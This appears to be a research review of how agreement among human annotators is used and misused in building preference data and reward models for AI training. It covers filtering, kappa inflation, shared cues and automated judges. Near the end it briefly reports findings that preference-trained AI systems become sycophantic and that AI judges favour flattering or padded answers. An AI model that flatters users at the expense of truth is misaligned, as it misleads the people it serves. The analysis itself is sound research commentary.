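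An annotator can also prefer different answers in different senses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes judgements of how good something is of its kind from preferences that take everything into account. An annotator might consider answer B the better explanation and still choose answer A because it is more enjoyable to read. If the instructions only ask which answer is "better", we can't tell from her label whether she was judging the quality of the explanation or giving her overall preference.

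### What is correct and what helps

Whether a response is correct is the closest parallel to whether a person is trustworthy, because agreement among raters doesn't settle either question. If every annotator believed that the Earth is closer to the Sun in July than in January, they would all be wrong. Guidelines are slightly different because the people who wrote them can decide what an unclear rule means, but annotators who all misread a rule in the same way are still wrong about it.

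People may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared comments on ableist language by a human annotator and by an AI system. They preferred the AI's comments 43.9% of the time and the human's 23.4%, with no preference in the remaining cases. Yet the two performed similarly on accuracy, and participants favoured the AI for its style and structure. Treating their preference as a measure of accuracy would therefore overrate the AI. However, the accuracy comparison relied on whether participants agreed with the comments, so it was not independent of their judgement.

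Whether an answer helps the user depends on what happens later, which annotators almost never see. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people can click on a link without benefiting from it. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to give patients answers that comfort them in the moment instead of answers that help them over time. Annotators could agree completely about which answer is more comforting, and be right, but it would be a mistake to use their agreement as a measure of health.

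### Do annotators have preferences to report?

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic problem that some annotators may have no preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly correlated over time. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotations into four types:

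- Non-attitudes are answers with no preference behind them.
- Constructed preferences are judgements that annotators put together on the spot from whatever stands out.
- Measurement artifacts come from problems with the task, such as an annotator who misreads it.
- Genuine preferences reflect the annotator's values or tastes, and tend to be stable over time and across wordings.

They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with ambiguous questions and questions about values.

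To measure inconsistency, they found pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The pairs came from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

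Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved essentially identical answers, so the annotator may have had a reason to change the score in the others. The rate was about 55% in a robustness check with a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, so the true figure is unclear.

The problem is larger in PluriHarms, where the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests. In four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are cases where an annotator rated that request more than 15 points higher, which is what the researchers thought a careful annotator should do. Their stricter classification is more informative. It includes gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and gaps of more than 15 points in the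 wrong direction, which together make up 78 of the observations (11.6%).

One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a very similar request in different words. The annotators as a group also rated the first wording as more harmful, by an average of 15 points. Either the two requests weren't equivalent, or many annotators responded to the same superficial cue.

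Ghafouri and colleagues then classified by hand the 44 PRISM cases where ratings were inconsistent even though the prompt, answer and AI model were the same. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't indicate how common non-attitudes are in general, because the cases were all inconsistent ratings. They also depend on the researchers' own views about which topics people could plausibly have preferences about. For example, the researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had treated such content as a reason to do so.

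For the effect on group judgements, they used a different measure:

inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within a harm theme / variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings.

The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements too permissive, so its effect won't average out. But the ratio also rises when an annotator makes sensible distinctions. Someone who gives 10 to a request for advice on preventing self-injury and 90 to a request for methods will have a high variance within that theme. The stricter annotators may be more reliable, or they may just distinguish less between requests on the same theme. Deciding between these explanations would require a separate criterion for harm.

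Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators at a time, in which 17 verdicts changed with only the more consistent annotators and 11 with only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% may combine both counts. Any selection of annotators would change some close verdicts, so the comparison needs a control group of randomly chosen annotators. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

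They provide good evidence that some annotators give very different scores to the same content, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens or why. Their argument that developers should check what labels measure before combining them doesn't depend on the exact rates.

A label could pass their tests and still be incorrect. An annotator who sincerely believes that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer may choose the answer that says so every time, whatever the order or wording. Her preference would be genuine, but the explanation she favours would be wrong.

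### When no single label is correct

Many researchers think disagreement often reflects real differences in values, in which case there may be no single correct label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes most disagreements in preference data to annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. It also finds that reward models trained on majority labels predict a clear preference for one answer even when annotators are divided. *PluriHarms* likewise treats disagreement as meaningful, although Ghafouri and colleagues use its data to argue that some ratings aren't preferences.

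Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Both are defensible, but a system that rewards only the majority's choice will lose one of them. A fuller answer could resolve this ambiguity. A better example of a conflict of values is a survey they cite, in which 49% of young Malaysians supported privileges based on ethnicity and 48% favoured equal treatment. More information might change some minds, but there is no reason to expect it to produce agreement.

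Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts a majority accepted more than one answer. The participants' written reasons are better evidence than this figure that several answers are often valid, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted answer.

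Disagreement between annotators can be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained their judgements. A classifier guessing at random would identify the annotator 25% of the time. The trained classifier did so 57% of the time from a single judgement and explanation, and 96% of the time from an average of 50 of them. Random error could not produce such a lasting pattern, but part of the pattern is writing style, and a person can also make the same mistake consistently.

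*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) therefore separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines from disagreement caused by personal beliefs, and recommends preserving only disagreement caused by beliefs. This is sensible, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues strongly for keeping differences in values in preference data, concedes that they are still hard to tell apart from errors in practice.

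The argument from values applies only to some questions. Two people may reasonably want different answers about ethnic privileges, but not about what causes summer. A single answer can raise both kinds of question, for instance if it gets the facts wrong in a tone that some users like and others don't.

Agreement has a different role when the question is about values. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. On this view, agreement is part of what makes a principle suitable for an AI system. But he warns that people's existing preferences may be a poor guide, because those who have had few opportunities often learn to want less. Even a unanimous vote doesn't meet the standard of endorsement on reflection if raters chose quickly between two answers.

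## How is annotator agreement used in making preference data?

Developers use agreement to choose annotators, monitor their work, combine their labels, decide which pairs of answers to keep, describe data quality and score the resulting models. Many of these uses are sound because disagreement often exposes careless work or unclear instructions, but agreement among annotators does not establish that their labels are correct.

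### Choosing and monitoring annotators

In an early attempt to train language models on human choices, Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave 5% of the questions to five annotators each to measure agreement. Annotators chose the best of four texts, so random choices would have matched 25% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, two annotators agreed 46% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. On another task, about the sentiment of texts, two annotators agreed 38% of the time, and an annotator and a researcher 44%. For summaries, the annotators seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) reports that the annotators considered the trained system's summaries good, while the researchers considered them fairly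 poor.

Stiennon and colleagues trained new annotators on a shared set of summaries and often told them which summary the researchers preferred and why. They kept only annotators who met minimum levels of speed and agreement with the researchers. About 10–20% of each annotator's later questions came from a shared pool. The researchers treated agreement on this pool as one of several "crude measures of quality", showed annotators where they disagreed and fired those who performed worst.

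The researchers call an annotator's rate of agreement with them "labeler accuracy". This is defensible because they had defined a good summary as one they judged to be good. But two researchers agreed only 73% of the time, so one researcher's choice was a rough criterion. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, either because discussion corrected mistakes or because some researchers deferred to others.

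Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a similar test to hire annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system that follows written instructions. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked answers, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. They looked for at least 75% agreement on both tasks but did not apply the cutoff strictly. They also hired a second group of annotators without screening. The table shows the agreement rates from both projects. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree about 50% of the time.

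| Project | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2020) | Annotator and researcher | 77% ± 2 |
| Summaries (2020) | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| Summaries (2020) | Two annotators, training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Two screened annotators | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

The unscreened annotators agreed more often than the screened ones. They may have had easier comparisons or followed simpler rules, but the difference is a reason not to rank groups of annotators by agreement alone.

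Annotators' instructions also affect what they agree on. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Two annotators who followed the training instructions could therefore have agreed on an answer that both would have rejected in the evaluation.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening annotators. Agreement with experts is better evidence of accuracy if the experts know more than the annotators. But a candidate annotator who notices something the experts missed will still lose marks for it.

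Some projects compare each annotator with the group. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared pairs of works for aesthetic quality, and each expert's ranking correlated with the consensus at .78 to .92. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper takes this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but experts who see no difference between two works could also be correct. The same experts agreed less when they rated works one at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that ratings and rankings can imply significantly different preferences, so high agreement in one format doesn't show which format measures preferences better.

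When users label answers to their own questions, there may be no second annotator. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is from their past choices between two models' answers, and uses that estimate to filter the data. This can catch users who click at random, but attentive users can still share a mistaken belief.

Disagreement is most useful when it prompts someone to find out why it happened. In *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from Nvidia (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated answers for helpfulness, coherence and three other qualities. Their initial agreement on coherence was low, with a weighted kappa of only .169 (the weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones). The team clarified several points in the guidelines, including whether annotators should consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence. Agreement on coherence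 then rose to .387, but the team also removed some annotations, so clearer instructions may explain only part of the rise.

### Combining labels and dropping disputed pairs

Majority voting reduces noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, because this let them label more pairs for the same effort.

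Later datasets often have several labels per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judge each pair, and tests its reward models against the majority's choice. It ignores ties, which make up about 26% of the annotations.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators judge each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if these were more than two points apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result. If it rounded to zero, they left the pair out of reward-model training.

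*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends having three annotators compare each pair of answers and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A 2–1 majority is 67% agreement, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

Researchers can also filter pairs by how consistent annotators are with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators often reversed slight preferences when they judged the same pairs again, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where the annotator had called one answer much better. This makes the test labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier.

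Wang, Zeng and colleagues drop pairs with large disagreements because the task may be too subjective or annotators may have missed something important. Both are good reasons to doubt a label, but the same rules can remove the score of the only annotator who noticed a mistake. Suppose four annotators prefer an answer that attributes summer to the Earth's distance from the Sun, and score the pair −2. A fifth looks up the Earth's orbit and scores the pair 3, in favor of the correct answer. The rule discards her score as an outlier, and the remaining annotators agree perfectly on the wrong answer.

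The HelpSteer3 team also made such mistakes less likely by letting annotators check facts with a search engine and requiring those who judged science questions to have a relevant degree. These measures are better evidence that the labels are correct than the agreement that remains after filtering.

It isn't clear that filtering by agreement produces better reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues write that "annotation quality, measured by inter-annotator agreement" is crucial for training. They report that the same base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, after training on HelpSteer2, 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data. But these datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of agreement. Stiennon and colleagues tested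 filtering more directly and found that it generally made their reward models less accurate, and that leaving out annotators who agreed less often did not help.

Other researchers keep the disagreement in the data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts the votes on each side in HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. This distinguishes a 2–1 split from a unanimous choice, but a mistake that every annotator makes will still look like a clear preference.

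### How filtering raises the reported agreement

Developers often report agreement after they have removed conflicting labels. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from .465 to .706 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept the three closest annotations for each sample and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Dropping about 10% of the samples for large disagreements raised it to .791. Altogether, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of the annotations.

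*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect even more clearly, because most of the rise in agreement comes from selection after annotators had finished. Weighted kappa was .489 for the raw preferences. It rose to .843 after the team kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped pairs where these differed by more than two points. It rose to .878 after they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which they take as a sign of good reliability.

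A calculation shows how much of this the filter can produce by itself. Suppose that three annotators choose completely at random among the six scores, so that kappa is zero. Of the 216 possible combinations, only 60 have a spread of two points or less: 27 with three negative scores, 27 with three positive scores and 6 that mix −1 and 1. Among these 60, weighted kappa is .83. If we also drop the 6 mixed combinations, because their averages round to zero, it is .86. (If the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point instead of two, the figures are .76 and .77.)

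The real annotators clearly weren't choosing at random. Their raw kappa was .489, and the spread rule removed about 10% of their pairs, whereas it would have removed 72% if they had chosen at random. The raw kappa is good evidence of moderate agreement, but the .878 adds very little to that evidence.

Kappa can overstate reliability when it is calculated after removing scores that are far apart. A new group of annotators would probably agree less, because their scores would be unfiltered.

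Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a weighted kappa of .890 for HelpSteer3-Preference under the heading "High Inter-Rater Reliability". They attribute it to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and disputed pairs. The kappa covers only the 40,476 pairs that passed a filter for agreement, so some of the agreement comes from the filtering.

### Higher agreement with lower accuracy

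An invented example shows how misleading agreement can be even without this selection effect. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and is equally likely to appear first or second. Annotators in Group A choose the longer answer 90% of the time, whatever its quality, and the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Annotators in Group B judge independently and are each right 75% of the time.

Two annotators in Group A both choose the longer answer in 81% of pairs and both choose the shorter one in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Each chooses the longer answer 90% of the time, and the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, so each is right 58% of the time (.9 × .6 + .1 × .4). Two annotators in Group B are each right 75% of the time. They are both right in 56.25% of pairs and both wrong in 6.25%, so they agree 62.5% of the time.

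| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 82% | 62.5% |
| Kappa | .64 | .25 |
| Accuracy of one annotator | 58% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 59% | 84% |
| Share of pairs on which three agree | 73% | 44% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 60% | 96% |

Group A looks much better than Group B when measured by agreement or kappa. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs would also keep more of Group A's data, although 40% of those labels would be wrong. The same rule works extremely well for Group B. Kappa is 1 in both groups after filtering.

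Kappa does not correct for the shared preference for length because its correction for chance agreement uses only how often annotators choose the first or second answer. If the developer recorded their choices as "longer" or "shorter" instead, kappa in Group A would be zero.

Monitoring annotators by agreement can make the problem worse. Suppose one annotator from Group B joins a team from Group A. She will agree with each colleague only 54% of the time, while they agree with one another 82% of the time. A rule that removes annotators who often disagree with others would remove the most accurate person on the team.

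For any two annotators who choose between two answers, one of which is correct, agreement places only loose limits on accuracy. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. If they agree on a share a of the pairs, then

(1 − a)/2 ≤ their average accuracy ≤ (1 + a)/2.

If every pair in the InstructGPT data had one correct answer, an agreement rate of 72.6% would be compatible with any average rater accuracy from about 14% to 86%. The low end is implausible, but developers need other evidence to rule it out.

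### What majority voting and Dawid-Skene assume

Majority voting works well in Group B because its annotators' errors are independent. Once we know which answer is better, learning that one annotator is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. In Group A, each annotator is wrong on 42% of pairs, but when one is wrong, another has a 79% chance of being wrong too, because they make the same mistakes when the shorter answer is better.

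With five annotators, the majority in Group B is right about 90% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% with more annotators. In Group A, the majority's accuracy never exceeds 60%, because additional votes only make it more certain which answer is longer.

HelpSteer3-Preference and similar datasets describe their annotators as independent, which usually means that they worked separately. This stops annotators from copying one another, but it does not make their errors statistically independent, because they can still share a preference for longer answers, for example.

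In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more sophisticated way to combine labels, which gives more weight to better annotators. It does not need to know the correct answers. In the simplest version, each annotator j has a single accuracy pⱼ. If the annotators' errors are independent, then

odds that the first answer is better = prior odds × product of the annotators' factors,

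where the factor is pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) if annotator j chooses the first answer and (1 − pⱼ)/pⱼ if she chooses the second. If three annotators with an accuracy of 75% all choose the first answer, and the prior odds are even, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. This is the 96% in the table. If all annotators are equally accurate and better than chance, the method gives the same result as a majority vote.

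The annotators' accuracies are unknown at the start, so the calculation estimates them in repeated steps. It can begin with the majority's labels and estimate how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability that each label is correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The full model estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each possible correct answer, so it can also represent an annotator who tends to favour one option.

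The method works if the annotators agree only because they are responding to the correct answer. In Group A, they agree because they are responding to length, but the data look exactly as they would if the longer answer were always correct and each annotator were right 90% of the time. With enough pairs, the model would estimate their accuracy at 90%, although it is 58%. When three of them agree, it would calculate the odds that they are right as 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, but the true odds are about 1.5 to 1.

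Adding the annotator from Group B would not help much. She chooses the longer answer in 55% of pairs, so the model would estimate her accuracy at 55% and give her choices almost no weight. The method is still useful for finding careless annotators if the other annotators' errors are mostly independent. But it can't detect from the labels alone that most annotators share a misleading cue.

### Scoring reward models and automated judges

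Developers usually test reward models by how well they predict human choices. To check whether their models had merely learned the tastes of particular annotators, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of new annotators 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had trained on. This is good evidence that the models learned something widely shared, but a shared preference for confident, wrong answers would produce the same result.

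Researchers also use agreement with human annotators to evaluate automated judges, which are AI systems that compare answers in place of those annotators. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, the best automated setup matched human annotators 67.4% of the time, and humans matched one another 67.0% of the time. This supports using the automated judge when the aim is to predict people's choices cheaply.

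An automated judge's agreement with annotators is weak evidence that the judge is right. A judge that always chose the longer answer would match the annotators in Group A 90% of the time, more often than they match one another, but it would be right on only 60% of pairs.

When humans hardly agree with each other, it means even less that a model matches their level of agreement. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), human annotators and GPT-4 judged which of two texts would better achieve a desired effect. Agreement (kappa) was .170 between humans and .219 between humans and GPT-4, and the paper concludes that GPT-4 is a "reasonable surrogate" for human annotators. GPT-4 may be no worse than an extra human annotator for this task, but these figures give little reason to trust either.

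Some papers describe agreement between judges as correctness. *PADMÉ* (2026) compares automatically generated labels with the majority vote of three annotators. Filtering raises agreement from 73.3% to 84.6%, which the paper describes as a rise in "label validity". *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checks the labels in preference datasets with a separate reward model, and counts a pair as "correctly preferred" when that model also scores the chosen answer higher. Disagreement between the label and the reward model is a good reason to recheck the pair. But if the reward model learned from labels with the same bias, its agreement is not independent confirmation.

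A test with verifiable answers is much better. One part of RewardBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and programming problems. The best model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 98.1% on it, which suggests that the model can recognise correct solutions. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues later pointed out that, in the mathematics problems, the preferred answers put the result in a box while the rejected ones put it under a heading, so part of a reward model's score could have come from the formatting.

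### How common is the mistake?

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, and they call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity.

Several interviewees already knew this. Most of those who managed annotation calculated agreement and tried to raise it, partly because they expected others to judge their data by it. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers should be doing. They may therefore have pursued agreement more to satisfy peer reviewers than because they misunderstood statistics.

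Trying to raise agreement can also change what the labels measure. Another interviewee's team marked gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where people constantly interrupt one another. The team annotated longer passages because this would increase agreement. But a stereotype that came up three times in an exchange then counted only once, although the interviewee thought the repetition would affect listeners.

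Harvey and colleagues recommend that teams find out why annotators disagree before trying to fix it, since better instructions will help if the guidelines are ambiguous but not if the item lacks the necessary information. They also say that agreement may not be meaningful for preference tasks at all. That goes too far if developers only want to predict what most people like.

Even work that explains the difference between agreement and validity well can confuse the two. James writes in his introduction that the consistency of human judgements "determines the validity of datasets and evaluations", but later states that agreement does not establish validity. He adds that tight deadlines can increase agreement by encouraging superficial judgements, and that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share biases.

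Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers make the mistake of inferring from agreement that preference labels are correct. Harvey and colleagues don't give a count, and they interviewed ten researchers, all in North America and mostly in law and education. James cites a review of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control, which is a different problem. A count would have to separate papers that report agreement only as a measure of reliability from those that treat it as proof of correctness, and many papers may be too unclear to classify.

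## Do preference annotators rely on the same misleading cues?

Annotators tend to favour answers formatted as lists, trust confident answers too readily and prefer texts that carry a human author's name. But the main studies do not show that these cues make annotators agree on wrong answers. Most measured an average bias or lacked an independent criterion, and some of the strongest biases appeared in AI models rather than in people.

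Consensual inaccuracy requires that annotators share a cue, that the cue makes them agree, and that it fails to track the criterion. A study has to show all three on the same items, because a cue may mislead annotators about some answers while they agree about others for good reasons.

### How much agreement can a bias produce?

The calculation for Group A, the invented annotators who favour longer answers, works for a bias of any strength. If annotators choose the longer answer with probability p but otherwise decide independently, then

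agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

| Choices that follow the cue | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 57% | 51% |
| 65% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |

Agreement rises with the square of the bias, so a small bias has almost no effect on it. With a few thousand choices, researchers could easily detect that annotators choose the longer answer 57% of the time, but this bias would raise agreement by only one percentage point.

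If annotators follow the cue more on some pairs than on others, they will agree more than the formula predicts. The formula therefore gives a minimum for agreement, and we can turn it around to get a maximum for cue use:

p ≤ ½ + √((agreement − ½)/2).

In the InstructGPT data, two screened annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so they could have chosen the longer answer in at most 84% of pairs. They could still share a large bias toward longer answers.

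### Length

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues that found a correlation between answer length and preference labels. The correlation doesn't show that length misled anyone, because longer answers may contain more useful information.

To separate length from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues edited the answers. They tested five features common in AI writing (padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and had people judge 100 pairs of answers for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

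Three annotators judged each pair of answers, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Across five features (padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), this preference had an average correlation of −.12 with the feature, compared with +.36 for a reward model's choices. Annotators liked lists, so the average correlation for the other four features must have been about −.15 or lower, meaning that on average those features slightly put annotators off. AI models, by contrast, chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs.

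This is some evidence against a shared preference for empty length, but the study may understate how much annotators usually favor padding. Participants had to justify each choice and knew that the researchers would reject careless work. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature is easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers. Participants, unlike the models, could declare a tie, and under the study's formula a pair counts against padding unless a majority chose the padded answer.

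The edits didn't always isolate length either. In one sample pair, the padded answer about exercise also includes how long to exercise each day and mentions a stress hormone, so some readers could reasonably prefer it.

Professional editors may count wordiness against a text. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues hired three copy-editors with 15 to 30 years of experience for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) to judge news articles and short answers to search queries. "Slop" is a popular name for low-quality text that seems AI-generated. The editors first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted passages with faults such as wordiness, irrelevance or factual errors.

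Wordiness clearly predicted the verdicts of two editors. The third editor's verdicts showed the same tendency, but no fault reliably predicted them. Factual errors strongly predicted the verdicts of only one editor. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the editors agreed on wordiness but weighted other faults, including factual errors, differently.

Yet the editors hardly agreed about which texts were slop. On the 55 texts that all three judged, kappa between pairs of editors was −.12, .01 and .11. Raters who share a cue will agree only if they also see it in the same texts. Kappa for whether a text contained any wordy passages was .37 for one pair of editors but .04 and .08 for the others. The editors seem to have agreed that wordiness is bad, but not on which texts were wordy.

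Even the shared opinion may have come from the instructions, which described slop as "overly verbose". The instructions also told editors to highlight faults after deciding that a text was slop, so they may have highlighted some passages to justify their verdict rather than to show how they reached it.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, come closest to showing that a shared cue misleads annotators. They gave AI systems hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. The systems summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do everyday tasks. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error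 to estimate the true rates.

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for confident answers than for cautious ones. Instructions to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of this comparison.

The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, but crowdworkers counted more. The cautious tone misled crowdworkers, making them more suspicious of the more accurate answers. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

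Crowdworkers also neglected a valid cue. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, but the crowdworkers' error counts did not vary significantly with complexity.

More assertive answers received higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of .68). Hosking and colleagues leave open which causes which, because a good answer may also seem more assertive. In an earlier experiment on 900 answers, they found that a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal did. Annotators who trust a confident answer may therefore miss some of its errors and give too little weight to those they notice.

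In a separate check, the researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer that a system had written for a different question. Annotators correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions, which don't depend on the question. Their general impression of the answer seems to have influenced their judgement of specific faults, which suggests how tone could affect judgements of fact.

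In the earlier experiment, the annotators' agreement on factual errors was .64 by Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance but, unlike kappa, can stay high when one label is rare. That experiment did not deliberately vary the tone of the answers, so the figure doesn't show that a confident tone produced the agreement.

There is some indirect evidence that annotators make the same mistakes. In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues used the most common label for each answer. If they did the same when they varied the tone, at least half of the annotators missed any error that the combined label missed. However, annotators can also miss the same error because none of them checked the facts, since someone who hasn't checked will naturally choose "no error" whatever the tone.

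The criterion is also imperfect, because the researchers knew their own hypothesis when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. Still, general inattention would not easily explain the opposite trends for cautious answers, because it should not make crowdworkers see more errors in more accurate answers.

Hosking and colleagues also cite Kabir and colleagues' study of answers to programming questions. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These percentages alone don't establish that participants preferred wrong answers, because all the ChatGPT answers they preferred could have been among the 48% without errors.

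### Formatting

Lists are the best candidate for a cue that makes annotators agree. In the edited pairs, AI models chose the list 89.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the reward models preferred lists about as strongly as the annotators did. The reward models and the human majority disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs.

If the majority of three annotators also chose the list in about 90% of pairs, and each annotator was equally likely to choose it, then each chose it about 80% of the time. By the formula above, two annotators would agree on at least 68% of pairs. This estimate is rough, but the effect is much larger than a small average bias could produce.

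Annotators' preference for lists doesn't show that lists misled them. The list and the prose were supposed to contain the same information, so neither was more correct, and many people find lists easier to read. The preference would be a mistake if it led annotators to choose a list with a factual error over correct prose, but that couldn't be tested with these pairs.

The attraction of lists is weaker in ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. Other differences between the answers presumably affected the labels too.

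### Agreement with the user's opinion

To test flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Annotators chose the flattering answer about half the time, while AI systems acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

We can't tell from an average near 50% whether annotators agree, because they might all prefer flattery on the same half of the questions, or each might choose at random. Similar averages can also come from very different choices. The reward models favoured flattery about as often as the annotators did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

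The edited answers may also have been too obvious. One sample answer opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Annotators who dislike this might still prefer an answer that quietly accepts the user's mistaken assumption. Also, many opinions about modern art can't be checked against a correct answer.

Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that training AI systems to satisfy preferences can make them sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. This finding concerns the behavior of trained systems, and it could hold even if annotators disagreed on individual answers.

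### Biases in a trained model

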